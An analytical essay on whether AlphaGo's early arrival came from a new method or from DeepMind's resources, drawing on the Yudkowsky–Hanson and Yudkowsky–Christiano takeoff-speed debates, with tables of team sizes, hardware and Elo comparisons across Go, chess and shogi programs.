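AlphaGo arrived ahead of the old trend by most ways of drawing the trend line, but people who accept that disagree about why. Some credit a new method, while others credit the resources that DeepMind put into a game on which hardly anyone had spent much money. The argument began soon after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui match, and most participants cared less about Go than about whether later AI systems might improve just as abruptly.

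### Adjusting the trend for people, data and chips

In *Modeling progress in AI*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) complained that theories about the pace of AI were rarely specific enough to test. He suggested ways to account for faster hardware and for the people doing the work.

In 2016 he applied the same idea to AlphaGo. He argued that the old trend in computer Go reflected small teams with modest hardware and data. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and far more hardware and data, so some improvement beyond that trend was to be expected. AlphaGo might have been a few years early compared with the unadjusted trend, but it was unclear whether it was still early after adjusting for these resources, because hardly anyone was modelling trends that way.

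Brundage also thought the ten-year forecasts quoted after the match were a poor sample of expert opinion. He cited a meeting of game-AI experts about a year earlier, where most had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. This is good evidence for the effort explanation, because the experts named the cause, and even the company, in advance. It would be stronger evidence if they had also predicted the size of the speed-up.

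### A big insight, or one more narrow tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew the opposite lesson. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and from specialised components that many firms build and trade. Yudkowsky thought a better overall design could outweigh both.

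*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during the Seoul match, argued that events in Go had supported Yudkowsky's view. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it had adopted few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. He wrote that DeepMind had mostly started afresh apart from tree search, and that a "big architectural insight" let it surpass everyone else's detailed work.

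He was largely right about the details. AlphaGo without its neural networks was weaker than Crazy Stone, partly because its rollouts contained less Go knowledge, so DeepMind won without refining those details as much as its rivals had. But it inherited more from earlier programs than he acknowledged, including rollouts and the methods for running many search threads at once.

His account of the five months between the two matches already includes a good deal of concentrated effort, since it describes a company that gets an exciting result, adds researchers and computing power, and soon gets a much more impressive one. He thought programs would pass through the human range so fast that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best players for "a week in late January". AlphaGo was gaining a little under 120 Elo points a month at the time, so a week added less than 30 points, enough to raise a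 player's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. His claim holds only if "about as good" means almost exactly equal.

After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a warning that the result partly invalidated the piece. He suspected that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs" and expected later programs to settle the matter within a few years. The phrase fits KataGo rather well, since newly trained attackers were still beating it in 2024.

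Hanson set out his general view a month after the match, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He said that an innovation can put a firm far ahead within its own industry but almost never across the whole economy, and that other firms usually copy it fairly soon. He did not mention AlphaGo, but if Go is like one small industry, DeepMind's lead was not unusual by his argument.

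AlphaGo Zero sharpened the disagreement. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program, and made it stronger. Hanson had expected such knowledge to slow any newcomer. Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen the speed either, and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied the same month that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Sorting algorithms and linear regression also outperform people at narrow tasks, and AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. Most software solves problems by combining many of these tools in complicated ways. He thought a system able to do most of the jobs in an economy would need that complexity too, so finding one more tool was weak evidence of how close anyone was to building such a system.

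Hanson's reply is reasonable about general AI, but he conceded most of Yudkowsky's point about Go by accepting that design can matter a great deal in a simple system for a specific task. AlphaZero later learned chess and shogi by the same method, which makes the system look more general than a Go program, although each game needed its own training run.

KataGo's history gives more support to Hanson's emphasis on detail. Its gain in efficiency came from many separate changes, including the return of some Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had discarded. A simple design produced the large jump, and the next improvements came from the sort of accumulated detail Hanson emphasized.

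### Few people and little money

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing for gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected advanced AI to arrive through continuous acceleration rather than a breakthrough in a small group. He argued that before anyone can build an extremely capable system, someone can build a slightly worse one, and probably will if such systems are valuable. He still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt rise to superhuman AI.

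Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky objected that a program with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95% of the finished program's ability. AlphaGo was one of his examples, because it reached a new level of strength with mostly familiar ingredients.

Christiano answered that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over from a single programmer as the maker of the best program. Zen, for instance, was mostly the work of one person. Where many well-funded groups compete, they have already made the easy improvements, so a newcomer cannot gain as much at once. He therefore expected large jumps to become rarer as a technology attracted more money.

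Yudkowsky did not dispute that few people had worked on Go. He said that companies were spending billions on better software, yet nobody else had assigned about 15 people to anything like AlphaGo and given them the use of a large company's chips. He thought major advances often happen in poorly funded parts of large fields, and gave the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor as examples.

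A few days later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that general spending on software was the wrong measure, because there had been "extremely little investment" in Go itself. Yudkowsky doubted that even heavy investment makes progress smooth. He had been reading for weeks about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, but stock markets were only then falling over them. If professional traders reacted that late, he saw no reason to expect well-timed investment in AI. Christiano pointed out that the American market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down for two weeks.

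The two men thus agreed on the most important fact about Go and disagreed about how typical it was. Whether a field looks neglected depends largely on where one draws its boundary. Very few people worked on Go programming in 2014, but software was crowded, and so was AI to a lesser degree. Anyone who picks the boundary after a jump in progress can usually find one that makes the field look neglected. Christiano offered a test that is harder to adjust after the fact. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than the money spent on it. AlphaGo brought DeepMind great prestige, but hardly anyone needed to buy a superhuman Go player, so it is not a clear counterexample.

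His estimate of the jump grew during the conversation. Starting from a trend of one stone a year, Christiano and colleagues heard him put DeepMind about five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen handicap stones with hindsight to make the record look smooth, and asked what a graph of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, and that the trend came from a study published before AlphaGo. He then reworked the figures in Elo:

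- DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012.
- At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead.
- Faster hardware and inflated ratings lower the figure, and his final guess was about ten years.

The 3,200 points nearly match the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version of Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested in 2015. If his figure comes from that comparison, the gain took about two years instead of five, and the lead before any deductions is 14 years. Christiano conceded that ten years was "a lot bigger than 5", so he has to explain a larger jump than the one he started with.

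### Who built the programs, and with what

The record supports Christiano's description of the field. Before AlphaGo, the best programs came from individuals or small groups, who rarely had much hardware.

| Program | Main builders | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo, 2008 | Yizao Wang, Sylvain Gelly and others | 800 four-core nodes for one match |
| Clark and Storkey's network, 2014 | Two people | One GPU for four days of training |
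| Crazy Stone, 2015 | Rémi Coulom | 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tests |
| Zen, 2015 | Mostly Yoji Ojima | 8 CPUs in DeepMind's tests |
| Darkforest, early 2016 | Mostly Yuandong Tian | 44 GPUs to play |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 15 to 20 people | 50 GPUs to train, 176 to play |
| Fine Art, 2017 | 13 people | Not published |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 17 named authors | About 2,000 TPUs to train, 4 to play |
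| KataGo, 2019 | Mostly David Wu | About 27 GPUs for 19 days |

Author lists are a rough guide to how many people worked on a project. The AlphaGo Zero paper (Silver et al.) lists 17 authors, including Hassabis, who was running the company, and Fan Hui. If 15 to 20 people had worked full time from the policy-network paper of December 2014 until the Seoul match, they would have done 19 to 25 person-years of work. The true figure is probably lower, but it is still far more than Ojima or Coulom could have done in the same 15 months.

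The difference in training hardware was larger. The published training times for AlphaGo's networks in 2015 total 29 to 42 days on 50 GPUs, or 1,450 to 2,100 GPU-days. Clark and Storkey used four GPU-days. The AlphaGo total excludes generating the self-play games used to train the value network. Financial costs are harder to compare because most estimates are for AlphaGo Zero, whose final run probably cost millions of dollars.

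### More of the old effort

Earlier programs on large machines remained far from professional play, which suggests that resources alone were not enough. MoGo needed nine handicap stones to beat a professional in 2008, even on a supercomputer, and Crazy Stone soon did about as well on a PC.

The Elo ratings lead to the same conclusion. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 1,810 points above Crazy Stone. If each doubling of processors added 100 points, a generous estimate for a program of that strength, Crazy Stone would have needed just over 18 doublings to catch up, which means going from 32 processors to about nine million.

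Hardware alone could not have made the older method succeed. But Brundage and Christiano were both talking about more than hardware. A large team also finds better methods, and that effect was untested before 2015 because no comparable laboratory had worked on Go.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that most reasonable assumptions about how progress depends on research spending would give roughly the right answer for AlphaGo Zero. Those assumptions give very different answers for AlphaGo. The table shows the expected progress, in grades a year, if one programmer had set the pace and DeepMind replaced that person with 15.

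| Earlier rate | If progress is proportional to the number of people | If it grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (1989 to 2015) | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.17 (2012 to 2015) | 2.6 | 0.7 |

AlphaGo gained about four grades in the year before the Seoul match. Concentrated effort would account for more than twice that gain under one assumption about how progress depends on effort, and only about a sixth of it under the other. Both assumptions are defensible, so until someone measures how progress in Go depended on effort before 2015, this explanation can fit almost any result.

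### How rare was the insight?

Yudkowsky spoke of a big insight in 2016 and of "a very small amount of innovation" in 2021. These are compatible if a small change can have a large effect, which is his central argument. Sarah Dean's 2026 retrospective also describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard pieces, which fits Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views equally well.

In 2017 Yudkowsky named two possible barriers to copying AlphaGo Zero, Google's TPUs and DeepMind's private expertise in making known ideas work together. Neither prevented copying for long. Facebook AI (2019) reports that Facebook's copy was soon beating top professionals, and KataGo then matched the final version of that copy with at most 28 GPUs, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. Facebook's researchers did lose time over settings that DeepMind's paper had left out, so private expertise made some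 difference.

But fast copying is weak evidence that the idea was easy to find. DeepMind had published the method and proof that it worked, which was just as useful. Independent invention is better evidence, and it happened with two of the main ideas. A timeline from the University of Alberta lists the policy networks from Edinburgh and from the future AlphaGo group as independent work. Anthony and colleagues also independently developed AlphaGo Zero's training loop, using Hex instead of Go.

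The value network is the best candidate for a rare insight. No other team seems to have had one of comparable quality before the paper came out, and Hideki Kato of the Zen team had doubted that anyone could train one. Without a value network, AlphaGo would still have led the other programs, but its rating on a single machine implies that it would have won about 6% of its games against Fan Hui. If the cluster had added its usual 250 points, AlphaGo would have won 20%.

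Kato's doubt makes sense given the computation involved. The network needed 30 million self-play games. At 200 moves a game and 3 milliseconds a move, one GPU would take about 208 days to play them in sequence. Training the network took another 350 GPU-days. A programmer with one GPU would therefore have waited about a year and a half to see whether the idea worked, and a mistake in the set-up could have wasted all that time. With 50 GPUs, the wait was 11 days. Processing positions in batches would shorten both waits, but the programmer with one GPU would still get far fewer attempts.

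### A method that could use the money

The value network is hard to classify as either insight or effort, because DeepMind's hardware made the idea practical to test. This suggests that both contributed to computer Go's rise. Neural networks let Go programs turn large amounts of computation into playing strength, which older programs had done poorly, and DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory, then supplied the computation all at once.

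The ablations fit this account well, since the chips and the networks added much more together than either could have alone. Ordinary growth might have taken years to reach the same scale. An individual programmer would have bought one graphics processor, then a few more as prices fell, and ratings would have climbed in smaller steps.

Facebook's Darkforest had a wealthy company behind it and a good policy network, but it only drew level with Zen and Crazy Stone. Those two advantages were evidently not enough. Darkforest lacked both a value network and a large team, so its results don't show which of these it needed more.

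After the first AlphaGo paper made the method available to other teams, differences in resources should have mattered more. Zen's small team reached professional strength with four GPUs. Tencent put 13 people on Fine Art, apparently with much more hardware, and by March 2017 Fine Art was clearly stronger than Zen. This comparison covers only two programs, though, and the difference may partly reflect the method Tencent's team devised for producing self-play games.

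### The same method in a crowded field

Chess offers a partial test of Christiano's argument, since programmers had worked on it much harder than on Go. He asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump on a graph of chess strength. Yudkowsky guessed there had been one, but had no firm view. He also noted that DeepMind had aimed for a general program, not the strongest possible chess player.

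AlphaZero's chess match with Stockfish gives a rough answer. Counting draws as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57.5%, equivalent to a lead of 52 Elo points, or about one year of progress at chess's long-run rate of roughly 50 points a year. In Go, a very similar method reached a rating more than 3,000 points above Crazy Stone's. Even if the Go ratings exaggerate that gap by a factor of two, it is still far larger than AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish.

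This is what Christiano's view predicts, and it is the strongest support for that view in the record of these programs. But frequent draws keep scores close to 50% in top-level chess, so 52 points may understate the difference in quality. Chess programs also already had a sound way to evaluate positions, while Go programs had never had one, so a believer in insight could say that the value network solved a problem chess programmers did not have. Shogi falls in between, with a 91% win rate that corresponds to about 400 points. Shogi programs also had workable evaluation formulas, so some of the difference between chess and shogi may come from the amount of earlier work, but checking this would require counting the people and machines behind each.

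### What would separate the explanations

Several of the most cited facts fit every account, including AlphaGo's familiar ingredients. Its rapid gains between October 2015 and March 2016 do too, because DeepMind was improving the method and adding resources at the same time. Claiming the jump as support afterwards also does not make it evidence for a theory. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed sharply over this. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo as a success for his theory without having predicted it, and said that he himself deserved little credit for explaining Go in retrospect.

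Evidence from inside DeepMind would help more. Issawiki asks how many designs the team tried before it settled on AlphaGo's, and how good the second-best one was. A long series of versions, each slightly stronger than the last, would be evidence for steady effort, while a sudden success after most designs had failed would be evidence for insight. The published ratings don't show which happened, because they start with the finished program.

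The same page discusses whether Go programs would have improved more smoothly if there had been money in them, and suggests that an experiment could in principle test this. It compares the idea to an AI Impacts proposal to give students modern computers but only the understanding of neural networks that researchers had in the 1970s or 1980s. For Go, the equivalent would be a team of 15 with DeepMind's hardware but no knowledge of research published after 2013. It would be hard to find 15 capable programmers who had never heard how AlphaGo worked.
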